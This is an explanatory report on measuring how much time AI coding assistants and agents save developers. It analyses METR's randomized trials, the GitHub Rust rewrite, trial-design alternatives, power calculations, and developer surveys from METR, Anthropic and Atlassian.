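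Data from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, show a similar but weaker pattern (METR, 2026). In a regression on these data, tasks took 12% less time with AI when developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% less otherwise. This is weak evidence that developers knew where AI would help, because the one-hour cutoff was one of several possible choices, and the difference may come from task length, since only long tasks can save an hour.

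### Developers who may have underestimated AI

In the web-server experiment, Peng and colleagues asked the freelancers who had used Copilot how much it had helped. The freelancers estimated, on average, a 35% increase in productivity. Peng and colleagues measured a 56% reduction in time and concluded that the freelancers had underestimated the benefit.

The two percentages are on different scales, which hides part of the gap. Working at a 35% higher rate takes 26% less time, which would have cut the 161-minute average without Copilot to 119 minutes. If participants meant 35% less time, the average would have fallen to 105 minutes. The group with Copilot averaged 71 minutes, so participants seem to have underestimated the time saved under either reading.

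However, the measurement was imprecise, and its confidence interval includes both readings of the participants' estimate. The participants may have been about right, and the experiment may by chance have measured a larger saving than Copilot usually gave on this task.

The freelancers who had worked without Copilot watched a one-minute video about it and then estimated how much it would have helped them. Their average answer was also 35%. Using Copilot for over an hour therefore made no visible difference to people's estimates of its effect, but it did make them value the tool more. When Peng and colleagues asked for the highest monthly price at which people would want to hear about Copilot's release, the average was $27 among those who had used it and $17 among those who hadn't.

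Developers in both studies thought AI saved them between a fifth and a third of their time, but the measured effects ranged from 56% less time to 19% more. Developers may give a moderate figure whatever AI's real effect is, and so overestimate the savings when AI helps little and underestimate them when it helps a lot. People in the timing experiments similarly pulled their judgements towards the middle of a range. This explanation is only a guess, because there are only two studies and they differ in almost everything else. If it is right, developers using the much stronger agents of late 2026 could be underestimating their savings.

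*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, finds that results are most positive when studies report perceptions, while objective measurements include many more neutral and negative results. This is consistent with developers usually overestimating how much AI helps, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the perceptions and the measurements often come from different people using different tools. They may also concern different things, since someone can feel more productive without finishing tasks sooner.

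Few studies compare developers' estimates of the time AI saves with measured times. *AI Tools in Software Development* (2026), a study of developers' perceptions, lists examining perceived and measured outcomes together as future research. In the evidence so far, developers do not consistently overestimate or underestimate the savings, so there is no standard discount to apply to a developer's claim that AI saves 20%.

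### Why developers misjudged the saving

The 19% slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial was calculated from times the developers reported themselves. They therefore knew roughly how long their tasks had taken, but misjudged how that compared with working without AI.

Developers do each task either with AI or without it, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. The tasks in the AI group took about 135 minutes on average. For AI to have saved 20%, they would have had to take about 169 minutes without it, but developers had forecast 116. Tasks done without AI took about as long as forecast, which makes it less believable that developers underestimated the AI group's tasks by this much overall. But a developer would have had to add up both groups and compare them to notice this, because a single task that overruns just looks harder than expected.

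This explanation fits the trial well, but Becker and colleagues did not test it. A test would require showing some developers their running totals and seeing whether their beliefs changed. The small drop from a forecast saving of 24% to a recalled saving of 20% doesn't tell us how much the developers learned because, as *ai developer productivity* points out, forecasting individual tasks and summing up a whole study are different judgements.

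People who had not done the work with AI also expected it to save time. The outside experts predicted savings of almost 40%, and the freelancers who had only watched a video gave the same estimate as those who had used Copilot. This is the best evidence that developers' estimates partly reflect what they already believed about AI. It doesn't show that publicity created those beliefs, since by 2025 experts could also have read the earlier experiments, which had found savings of 21% and 56%.

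The trial itself may have encouraged optimism. *ai developer productivity* notes that METR called it a "Human Uplift Pilot" and told developers that they might like to know whether AI "actually speeds you up". Asking for forecasts with and without AI also suggests that the two should differ. These concerns are reasonable for the forecasts but less convincing for the recollections, because the final question gave equal space to AI making people faster, making them slower and having no effect. The essay also raises a concern about payments for accurate estimates, but METR offered those to the outside experts, not the developers.

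Developers often describe AI's benefit as a reduction in effort, and they may well assume that a task that felt easier also took less time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and one participant said that boring jobs such as updating tests were "10x less effort" with AI. In METR's trial, one developer said they "didn't really think about some of the problems" when using AI, though developers disagreed about whether it reduced effort.

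Some developers, however, distinguish between liking a tool and saving time with it. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports on 2,898 engineers who answered questions about Copilot. Nearly 400 were very satisfied with it although they thought it saved them only 30 minutes a week, while more than 100 thought it saved them over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied. Few engineers would have given these answers if everyone based their time estimates on how much they liked the tool. Nobody timed the engineers, though, so effort could still have distorted their sense of time.

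**Waiting and idle time that developers forget.** The recordings confirm that using AI added waiting and idle time. One participant said they used to open social media while a prompt ran and stay there much longer than the prompt took, though they did this less during the study.

If developers forgot the time they spent waiting for AI output, that can explain only a small part of the error. On the 60-minute task, the recalled time was 48 minutes and the measured time was 71, a gap of 23 minutes. Waiting took only about 3 minutes, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took another 6, so forgetting both would explain about 9 minutes of the gap. Developers also seem to have counted this time when they reported each task, because their reports matched the recordings. If they forgot it, they did so later, when thinking about the study as a whole.

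A few impressive successes can outweigh many small losses in a developer's memory. If AI saves three hours on one task but adds half an hour to each of seven others, the developer has lost half an hour overall but may mainly remember the three hours saved. One developer in the trial thought AI had saved three hours on Git hooks. Another compared the appeal of AI to that of a button with a small chance of solving the whole problem at once, which is more fun to press than debugging by hand. These are anecdotes, and no one has checked whether the developers with the most striking successes made the largest errors.

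*ai developer productivity* raises the related possibility that developers gave too much weight to their last task when estimating the time saved. It suggests asking about the saving immediately after each task, which would reduce the effect of selective memory. Developers would still have to guess how long the task would have taken without AI.

### How far the result applies

The forecasts cover 246 tasks, but the recollections are only 16 answers, one from each developer. Developers gave these answers in final interviews between a day and about six weeks after their last task, so some were recalling work from weeks earlier. An average over so few people can't show how common the error is among developers in general, or whether more experience with AI reduces it.

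The size of the error also depends on how much AI helped, which *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* suggests could vary widely between settings. An estimate of a 20% saving could be much too high at one company and much too low at another.

The tools have changed too. In METR's second trial, developers who had also taken part in the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI. This is close to the saving that developers in the first trial had wrongly recalled a few months earlier, although METR considers the new estimate unreliable. Developers who held the same belief throughout 2025 could have gone from badly wrong to nearly right just because the tools changed. METR still treats developers' reports of very high speedups with caution because of the first trial's results.

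### Correcting forecasts of AI-assisted work

A developer can correct forecasts for work with AI by keeping a log of them. The public data from the early-2025 trial, which Reinhart describes, include most of the columns such a log needs: the forecast with AI, the forecast without it, whether AI was allowed, and the minutes spent before and after review. The developer has to record each forecast before starting the work.

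Suppose a developer has logged ten tasks done with AI. The forecasts total 600 minutes and the actual times total 780, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is 1.3. If the developer first guesses that the next task will take 50 minutes with AI, the corrected forecast is 65. The log should keep the original 50, because otherwise the ratio will drift towards 1 and the developer may think the correction is no longer needed.

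The ratio of actual to forecast time for work with AI shouldn't be used to correct forecasts for work without it. In METR's trial, the average task took about 1.55 times its forecast with AI and 0.95 times its forecast without. Multiplying both forecasts by the same ratio would have corrected the schedule somewhat but left the predicted percentage time saving from AI unchanged.

The corrected forecast is also not enough to estimate how much time AI saves, because that depends on how long the task would take by hand. If the developer expects it to take 70 minutes by hand, the first forecast of 50 minutes implies a saving of 29%, and the corrected forecast of 65 implies 7%. But the 70 minutes is a forecast too, and may need correcting. If the developer's tasks without AI usually take 0.9 times their forecast, this one would take 63 minutes, so using AI would make it 2 minutes slower.

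To find that second ratio, the developer has to keep doing some tasks without AI. They should choose those tasks by coin flip after making both forecasts, because otherwise they may do by hand the tasks that suit AI least. Even then, if a developer's times vary as much as those in METR's trial, 20 tasks would measure AI's effect only to within a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. One participant who asked METR for their own result got a range from 40% less time with AI to three times as long.

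A developer would need roughly 180 tasks to estimate the effect to within about 20%, and the tools would probably change before they finished. The simpler log of work with AI needs far fewer tasks to be useful for planning, but it also goes out of date when a new model arrives, so recent tasks should count most.

Agents make even a simple time log harder to keep. Some developers in METR's second trial had trouble reporting how long a task took because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. A workable rule is to count the time spent writing instructions, watching the agent, checking its work and fixing it, and to leave out time spent on other tasks. The total measures how much of the developer's time the task needs, but not when it will be finished.

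## Why coding agents made timed trials harder to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the 19% slowdown from earlier that year. It described the results in February 2026 but warned that they were an unreliable guide to how much time AI was saving, mainly because more developers now refused to work without AI, which the trial required for about half of their tasks.

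The design was almost the same as before. Ten of the 16 original developers came back, and METR recruited 47 new developers, whose projects were more varied and included some that were smaller and newer. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR paid them $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also spread among open-source developers during 2025.

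| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR writes the second result as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. Both intervals from the second trial include zero. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives 6% less time, with an interval from about 17% less to 5% more. So the second trial on its own doesn't show that AI saved time.

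The evidence that AI's effect changed between the trials is better. If we treat the first and second rows as independent, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31%, with an interval from 5% to 50%. But the second row leaves out six of the original developers, who may differ from the ten who returned. METR believes, partly from talking to participants, that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

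In April 2026, the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warned that people were presenting the 18% figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not claimed.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable only for the tasks that developers submit. A trial's estimate can therefore be accurate for those tasks but very inaccurate for the work that developers withheld.

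Some developers chose not to take part. One who had been in the first trial was torn about returning, and wanted to help but said, "I really like using AI!" Another, who did join, compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR concludes that its data are missing the developers who expect the most from AI.

Other developers took part but didn't submit all their tasks. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks they held back is unknown. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, which left time savings of 90% out of the trial.

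A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 80% on the other four, but the developer keeps three of those four out of the trial.

| Tasks | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that AI helps a little | 360 | 324 | −10% |
| Four that AI helps a lot | 240 | 48 | −80% |
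| All ten | 600 | 372 | −38% |
| The seven the developer submits | 420 | 336 | −20% |

A perfectly run trial on the seven submitted tasks would find a 20% saving, but the saving across all ten of the developer's tasks is 38%. A regression on logarithms, which METR appears to have used again, would give savings of 27% for the seven tasks and 51% for all ten.

This is why METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. The argument assumes that developers withhold the tasks that AI actually speeds up most. That is plausible because, although developers badly misjudged the average saving in the first trial, they had some idea of which tasks suited AI. But the assumption could fail if developers withhold tasks because they are boring to do by hand, since AI may make boring work more pleasant without making it much faster. The lower bound is therefore a judgement about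 the probable direction of the error, and the data don't rule out a smaller saving.

METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, whose time savings may matter most.

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection worse, because developers were compensated less for tedious work. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks developers' rising expectations mattered more. The trial can't separate the two causes, because METR cut pay while the tools were improving and paid everyone the same rate.

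### Tasks abandoned without AI

Developers cause a different problem when they give up on tasks after random assignment, because this makes the two groups of tasks less comparable. In the first trial, developers left about as many tasks unfinished with AI as without it. In the second, METR heard that some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks.

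Suppose each group has ten tasks, each forecast to take one hour. Without AI, eight would take one hour and two would take five. AI halves the time of every task. If developers finish everything, the averages are 108 minutes without AI and 54 with it, a saving of 50%. If they give up on the two five-hour tasks when AI is forbidden, the average without AI drops to 60 minutes and the saving appears to be 10%.

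METR's regression compares tasks that had similar forecasts. This would help if developers had abandoned tasks they expected to be long, but it doesn't help here because nobody foresaw that the two tasks would be long.

Some developers also told METR that their finished work differed between tasks done with and without AI, for example in code quality or the amount of tests and documentation. If they spent some of their time with AI writing extra tests, the trial understates how much time AI saves. If they accepted worse code when using AI, the trial overstates the saving.

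### Two tasks in the same hour

Overlapping tasks also distort the times that developers report. Suppose a developer starts one agent on a bug at ten o'clock and a second agent on another bug just afterwards, then switches between them until both fixes are ready at eleven. The developer could honestly report an hour for each bug, so the logged time would add up to two hours even though the developer worked for only one.

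If each fix would have taken 75 minutes by hand, the developer saved 90 minutes out of 150, or 60%. But the logged time is 120 minutes, which makes the saving look like only 20%.

The developer can also overstate the saving. If the developer reports only ten minutes of typing and reading for each bug and forgets the 40 minutes spent watching and switching between them, the saving appears to be 87%.

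Overlapping work can affect even the tasks that developers do without AI. Some participants worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. If that was one of their "no AI" tasks, the agent's interruptions could have made it take longer, which would make AI look better than it was. The comparison assumes that allowing AI on one task doesn't change how long another takes, which is no longer true once tasks overlap.

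METR judged these timing problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks, but the timing problems are likely to get worse as developers run more agents at once. Screen recordings would help a little, but they wouldn't show which task a developer was thinking about while switching between four agents.

### How much the missing work could change the result

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a March 2026 analysis of METR's published data, examined whether the effect of AI differed between developers. Across the whole dataset, tasks took 6% less time with AI. When the analysis allowed the effect to vary by developer, the average saving was 7% and the largest for any one developer was 25%. This kind of model pulls each developer's estimate towards the average because, with only about 14 tasks per developer, an unusually large saving is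 probably partly luck.

The analysis then made a rough adjustment for the missing work, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It assumed that AI would save 7 percentage points more time on the missing tasks, the difference it had found between tasks with high and low forecast savings. It also assumed that AI would save the missing developers as much time as it had saved the developer it helped most. The four combinations of observed and missing tasks and developers then have savings of 7%, 14%, 25% and 32%, which average about 20%.

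The analyst chose these assumptions to produce a large saving, but acknowledges that they can't correct for work that nobody observed. They may still be too cautious. If half of all work resembled the trial's tasks, with a 6% saving, and AI saved 80% on the other half, the overall saving would be 43%. The data offer almost no basis for choosing between 20% and 43%.

### A rewrite that nobody will repeat by hand

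A trial isn't practical for some of the work that agents now do. In 2026, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent, replacing a program written in TypeScript with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. GitHub promoted this as the work of "one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026) gives a fuller account in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. The work took about 14.5 weeks, and agents wrote most of the code. The engineer, Stephen Toub, led the project, while colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that let programs in other languages use the new software.

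According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Toub said the rewrite took about $120,000 in AI use and roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimated that before agents it would have taken a whole team a year or two, and any claim about how much time the agents saved depends on that estimate.

The speedup factor also depends on whose time it counts:

- **Calendar time.** A year or two, divided by 14.5 weeks, gives a factor of 3.6x to 7.2x.
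- **Toub's working time.** If the team would have had five people, the rewrite by hand would have taken 260 to 520 weeks of work. Dividing that by Toub's three weeks gives 87x to 173x.
- **Everyone's working time.** If Toub's colleagues spent 20 weeks on the project between them, the factor falls to between 11x and 23x.

The team of five and the colleagues' 20 weeks are invented, but no one can say how much work the agents saved without figures like these.

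Nobody is going to check Toub's estimate, because that would mean paying a team for a year or more to write a program GitHub already has. Large projects done by hand typically overrun their estimates, so the true time without AI could be longer than two years. The estimate could also be too high, because Toub works for Microsoft, GitHub's owner, and published it after the project had succeeded. The width of the estimate, from one year to two, matters more than either point.

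It is also doubtful whether GitHub saved any time. The summary of Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". If so, without agents GitHub would have kept the old program and spent no time on a rewrite. This is task substitution, taking on work that wouldn't have been worth doing without AI. Participants in METR's second trial described a smaller version of this, saying that they attempted different kinds of tasks with agents.

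Rewrites also suit agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program acts as a specification for the new one, although agents tend to miss behaviour hidden in the old code. A large saving on a rewrite therefore doesn't imply a similar saving on a new product, where nobody can say exactly what the program should do in advance. Jovanović also notes that no human read all of the new Rust code, whereas a team writing it by hand would have read its own work.

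### Other ways to design a trial

METR's simplest idea for saving the experiment is to make it shorter and more intense, and possibly to pay developers more. A developer who won't give up AI on half their tasks for several months might do so for a few days. Researchers could also watch a short trial more closely and ask developers to work on one task at a time. But a 20-hour task would hardly fit into such a trial, and agents may save the most time on long tasks. Developers could also postpone the tasks they most want to do with AI until the trial was over.

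If researchers choose the tasks, developers can't withhold any. Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a trial of this kind, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, which took place in August 2026 at an Indian IT services firm. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees to three groups. One group of 849 had no AI, another had GitHub Copilot with a small Claude model, and the third had Copilot with a choice of small and large Claude models. Everyone had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks in an application whose code had never been online.

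The trial's design deals with several of METR's problems. The firm removed everyone's AI tools beforehand without announcing it, and employees learned their group only when they logged in, so nobody could stay away because of their group. A task with no submission scores zero, so people can't make their group look better by abandoning hard tasks.

The trial won't show how much time AI saves, though, because it measures the share of points people earn in a fixed time. Someone who solves all seven tasks in an hour gets the same score as someone who needs all the time allowed. Bennett and colleagues also removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt from the pasted instructions. That makes sense in a study of what people contribute, but it has the same effect as developers withholding the tasks that AI does best. The team has not posted results yet.

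Researchers can randomize by developer instead of by task, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Overlapping tasks then matter less, because researchers can compare how much each person finishes in a week without dividing the hours among tasks. Developers also have less reason to withhold particular tasks. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since half of them would have to give up AI completely.

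Companies have been able to withhold a tool from some developers when it was new and few people depended on it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that gave randomly chosen developers an older autocomplete tool. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. Even with 4,867 developers, the 95% interval for that increase is about 6% to 46%, because developers differ so much in how many tasks they finish. The companies later gave the tool to the comparison group too, so part of the analysis could use only the first 29 weeks at Microsoft and the first 21 at Accenture.

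A company could measure its teams' speed using the estimates they already make. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, proposes comparing the ratio of actual to estimated time with and without AI. If a team's tasks used to take three times as long as estimated and now take one and a half times as long, the team has become twice as fast. This works even if the estimates are far too low, as long as they are too low by the same proportion throughout.

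That condition fails if a team starts to expect help from AI. Suppose the team used to estimate 10 hours for a kind of task that took 20, so the ratio of actual to estimated time was 2. With AI, the task takes 12 hours. If the team still estimates 10, the ratio falls to 1.2, which correctly shows a 40% saving. If the team now estimates 6 because it expects AI to help, the ratio is still 2 and doesn't show the saving.

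Shore solves this by having people estimate each task before a random draw decides whether they will use AI, as in METR's first trial, which inspired the design. Shore also recommends mixing tasks done with and without AI over the same period. Companies often simplify their procedures when they introduce AI, so comparing last year with this year would credit AI with the effects of both changes.

However, a random draw again requires people to do some tasks without AI. A manager can insist on this more easily than METR can, but can't stop employees from putting off a task until they are allowed to use AI for it. Estimates can also influence how long the work takes. In data Shore shows from the video game *Star Citizen*, nearly a fifth of 112 tasks took almost exactly as long as estimated, which he reads as work expanding to fill the time. If developers do that, AI can halve the effort without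 changing the recorded time.

A trial can give its comparison group less AI instead of none. Shore suggests that companies may prefer to compare a lot of expensive AI with a little cheap AI. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot, and METR's pilot compared Claude Fable 5 with an older model. People are much more willing to accept these conditions than to work without AI, but the trial then measures only the advantage of one tool over another. In principle, speedup factors can be multiplied. If an old model is 1.5x faster than working by hand and a new one is 1.8x faster than the old one, the new one is 2.7x faster than working by hand. That holds only if both factors come from the same kinds of people and tasks, and measuring the first factor still requires someone to work without AI.

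### How many tasks a trial needs

A trial also needs enough tasks to tell AI's effect apart from ordinary variation in task times. For a trial that assigns AI task by task, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks in each group, *d* is the size of the effect on the natural logarithm of task time, and *s* is the standard deviation of that logarithm after accounting for the forecasts. If AI cuts time by 20%, *d* is |ln 0.8|, or 0.223. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when AI has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*.

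The difference between two averages has a standard error of *s* times the square root of 2/*n*. The effect has to be 2.8 times this standard error (1.96 + 0.84) for the trial to detect it 80% of the time. Solving for *n* gives the formula.

METR's first trial provides a value for *s*. Its confidence interval extended 0.155 either side of the estimate on the logarithmic scale, so the standard error was 0.155/1.96, or about 0.079. With 136 tasks in one group and 110 in the other, that implies an *s* of about 0.62. The number of tasks needed then falls quickly as the saving grows:

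| Saving to detect | Tasks per group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 540 |
| 20% | 120 |
| 30% | 47 |
| 50% | 13 |

The 240 tasks needed to detect a 20% time saving would cost about $72,000 in pay, at two hours a task and $150 an hour. The number of tasks needed may have grown since early 2025. If about half of the 800 tasks in METR's second trial allowed AI, the combined interval implies an *s* of about 0.8, which raises the number needed in each group from 120 to about 200.

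Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI requires more tasks than assigning AI task by task, because one developer's task times tend to be similar, so each additional task adds less information. The standard correction multiplies *n*, the number of tasks per group, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks per developer and *ρ* is the correlation between one developer's task times. With 15 tasks per developer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.4, which raises the 120 tasks per group to 288, or about 19 developers with AI and 19 without.

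If agents now save half the time or more on many tasks, even a small trial could detect the saving, provided developers submitted those tasks. A larger trial wouldn't correct for the tasks they withhold. If thousands of developers each submitted seven tasks out of ten, as in the example, the trial would measure the 20% saving on submitted tasks very precisely, but the saving on all their work would still be 38%.

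## What surveys of developers report

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, so they avoid the refusals that damaged METR's second trial. But they record only what people believe about AI's effect, and can't show whether those beliefs are right unless someone also times the work. Surveys can still show how beliefs differ between groups, and how they change when researchers ask the same people the same question again.

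METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students. Another 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers and 48 were founders or managers. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but using coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

The median respondent thought AI made their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. For one of the value questions, respondents also looked a year back and a year ahead:

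| Date | Median value gain |
|---|---|
| March 2025, recalled | 1.3x |
| March 2026, current | 2x |
| March 2027, expected | 2.5x |

The 1.3x figure for March 2025 is close to the gain that developers in METR's early-2025 trial had expected. But that trial measured a slowdown, so the agreement between these estimates doesn't show that they are correct.

### How the wording changes the answer

METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and asked about it in three ways:

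- How many months would it have taken without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"?
- If the team had to replace the respondent with people just like them but without AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

METR designed the questions about months and fractions to match, so someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second. However, the same people's answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected the question about copies to produce higher numbers, since several people lose time coordinating work that one person could do alone, but it found no clear sign of this.

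A question about speed is ambiguous in another way, because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI (36 plus 120), so the academic could honestly report a speedup of 3.9x. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and the speedup on the work they would have done anyway is 1x. If the website is worth as much as 8 hours of ordinary work, the value gain is 1.1x (44 hours' worth of work in 40 hours).

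All three figures describe the same week. METR suspects that respondents often include the extra tasks when they estimate speed, which would explain why its median for speed is higher than its medians for value. METR had expected an even larger gap.

Anthropic (2025) asked about output instead, in an August 2025 survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers. The best models they had at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They reported an average productivity gain of 50%, and recalled that it had been 20% a year earlier. The answers in the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, are ranges such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". A 50% gain on this scale is a 1.5x speedup, or 33% less time for the same work.

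The average is less precise than it looks because respondents chose from ranges. Six of the eight possible answers describe a gain, and 14% of respondents chose the highest, "more than 100%", which could mean just over twice as much work or ten times as much. Counting each of those answers as a 200% gain instead of 110% would raise the average by about 13 percentage points.

Anthropic also asked people how Claude affected the time they spent on types of work, such as debugging. On average, they reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. The time saved per task can be much larger than the drop in total time. For example, if an engineer used to fix 10 bugs in 10 hours each week and now fixes 18 in 9 hours, the time spent on debugging has fallen by only 10%, but the time per bug has fallen by half.

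Some respondents said they spent much more time on work they did with Claude. Several blamed cleaning up its code or understanding code they hadn't written. One said Claude helped them persist with tasks they would once have given up on immediately, which looks like a slowdown in a survey about time.

Anthropic's staff said that 59% of their work involved Claude and estimated that 27% of that portion would not have been done otherwise, so about a sixth of all their work may have been additional. They could estimate how long the additional work would have taken by hand, but nobody would have spent those hours on it.

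### Comparing answers from different years

Atlassian, the maker of the task tracker Jira, surveys developers every year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in the 2026 survey, the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell to 26%, from 68% a year earlier. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss news report on the same survey, puts the new figure at 25%.

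The 2025 survey covered 3,500 developers and managers in six countries (Atlassian, 2025), while the 2026 survey covered just over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders worldwide. Both samples are too large for chance alone to explain a fall of more than 40 percentage points, but the 2026 survey may have reached different kinds of developers.

The wording may have changed too. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) gives the 2025 answers as hours a week saved "on manual tasks using GenAI tools":

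| Hours saved a week | Share of developers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 1% |
| 4–10 | 31% |
| 11–20 | 46% |
| 21–30 | 19% |
| More than 30 | 3% |

The 68% is the sum of the last three rows. Inside IT reports the 2026 results without the survey question, so it isn't clear how much of the fall comes from a change in wording. The 2025 figure left out people who saved exactly ten hours, but that can't explain the fall, because including them in 2026 would have made the new figure higher.

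The 2025 answer ranges may have encouraged high answers. Someone who saves an hour a week has to choose the lowest option, which can look like admitting that they use the tools badly. In *Beyond the Commit*, by contrast, some engineers thought Copilot saved them only 30 minutes a week, and two hours was a large saving.

A change in the survey question had already distorted Atlassian's previous comparison. *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that 38% of developers saved any time with AI in 2024, and 99% in 2025. But the 2024 survey asked how helpful AI tools were in improving productivity, not how many hours they saved: 30% of developers answered not at all, 32% slightly, 22% moderately, 11% very and 5% extremely. The 38% is the sum of the last three answers, so it excludes developers who found AI slightly helpful. Including them would raise the 2024 figure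 to 70% and remove much of the apparent jump to 99%.

AI tools improved greatly between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, so worse tools are unlikely to explain the drop in hours saved. Inside IT reports that 87% of professionals in the 2026 survey agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, while 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code. Developers may also think of "hours saved" as hours they got back, and report none if they filled the time with more work. Or they may be so used to AI that they compare it with last year's tools instead of with working by hand.

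Inside IT reports that 72% of respondents said there was more friction in software development than before AI, while InfoQ reports that 28% noticed clearly less. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 72% may include people who noticed no change.

Surveying the same people more than once avoids the problem of changing samples. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* asked 95 professional engineers the same questions in October 2024 and April 2025. The researchers asked whether they felt they spent "more or less time" on each of six tasks when using an AI assistant, on a scale from "much less" to "much more". Of everyone who answered the April questionnaire, 82% felt they spent less time writing code.

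Among the engineers who rated the tasks both times, the ratings did not change by more than chance could explain for any single task. For writing code, 56% gave the same rating as before, 30% moved towards less time and 15% towards more. AI's effect may still have changed, because most people had already said "less" in October, and someone whose saving grew from 30% to 50% might choose the same word again. The study did find that the balance of time shifted from creating code towards checking it.

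That study can show the direction of change for the same people, but not how many hours they saved. Its question about productivity can't show hours saved either, because the researchers deliberately left "productivity" undefined. The recalled figures from METR and Anthropic do estimate the size of the change, but they depend on people remembering how useful AI was a year earlier. Someone impressed by today's tools may remember the old ones as worse than they seemed at the time, which would exaggerate the improvement.

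The surveys' results differ widely when converted to the same scale. In a 40-hour week, saving ten hours means that the same work would have taken 50 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.25x. The average gain at Anthropic corresponds to 20 hours saved. If the median threefold speedup in METR's survey applied to the whole week, it would save 80 hours, far beyond the top of Atlassian's 2025 scale. Respondents may have been thinking only of the tasks where they use AI. It is also easier to claim to work three times as fast than to claim to save 80 hours a week.

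### Who answers

About 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer, which would make the sample unrepresentative.

Suppose researchers email 10,000 developers, of whom 1,000 think AI triples the value of their work and 9,000 think it adds 20%. If 10% of the enthusiasts and 1% of the others reply, the researchers get 190 answers, a response rate of 1.9%. Because 100 of those answers come from enthusiasts, the survey's median is 3x, while the median for all 10,000 developers is 1.2x. The example is extreme, and a survey could instead understate the median if the heaviest users of AI were too busy to reply.

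METR paid about 70% of its respondents, an average of $200 each, which may have reduced this problem by giving people without strong views a reason to answer. It also recruited on X and through its staff's professional networks, where response rates were much higher. But people who know METR's staff are probably not typical developers.

Of the 132 responses to Anthropic's survey, 64 came from employees it messaged directly (31% of the 207 contacted) and 68 came through posts in its internal chat channels. All the respondents were judging their employer's tool, and the first item on the form was their name. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have encouraged favourable answers.

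### Checking answers without a clock

METR checked each respondent's answers for contradictions and assigned points for problems such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI coding tools in general, or reporting a gain on one measure and a loss on another. The most common problem was that even the lowest shares of working time a person gave for their activities added up to 150% or more.

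METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for having too many points. Making this filter stricter or looser barely affects most of its main results, but can change the median speedup of 3x.

The remaining answers agreed moderately well with each other. But someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles the value of their work can answer every question consistently. Respondents might also notice that several questions ask for nearly the same thing and make their answers match.

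Another check is to look at what people produced. METR examined the seven respondents who gave a value gain of 10x or more on at least two questions:

| What METR concluded | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Published work didn't support the claimed gain | 2 |
| Claims about what AI agents did seemed doubtful | 2 |
| Agents did a lot of useful work, but it probably increased speed or output more than value | 1 |
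| Too little information to judge | 2 |

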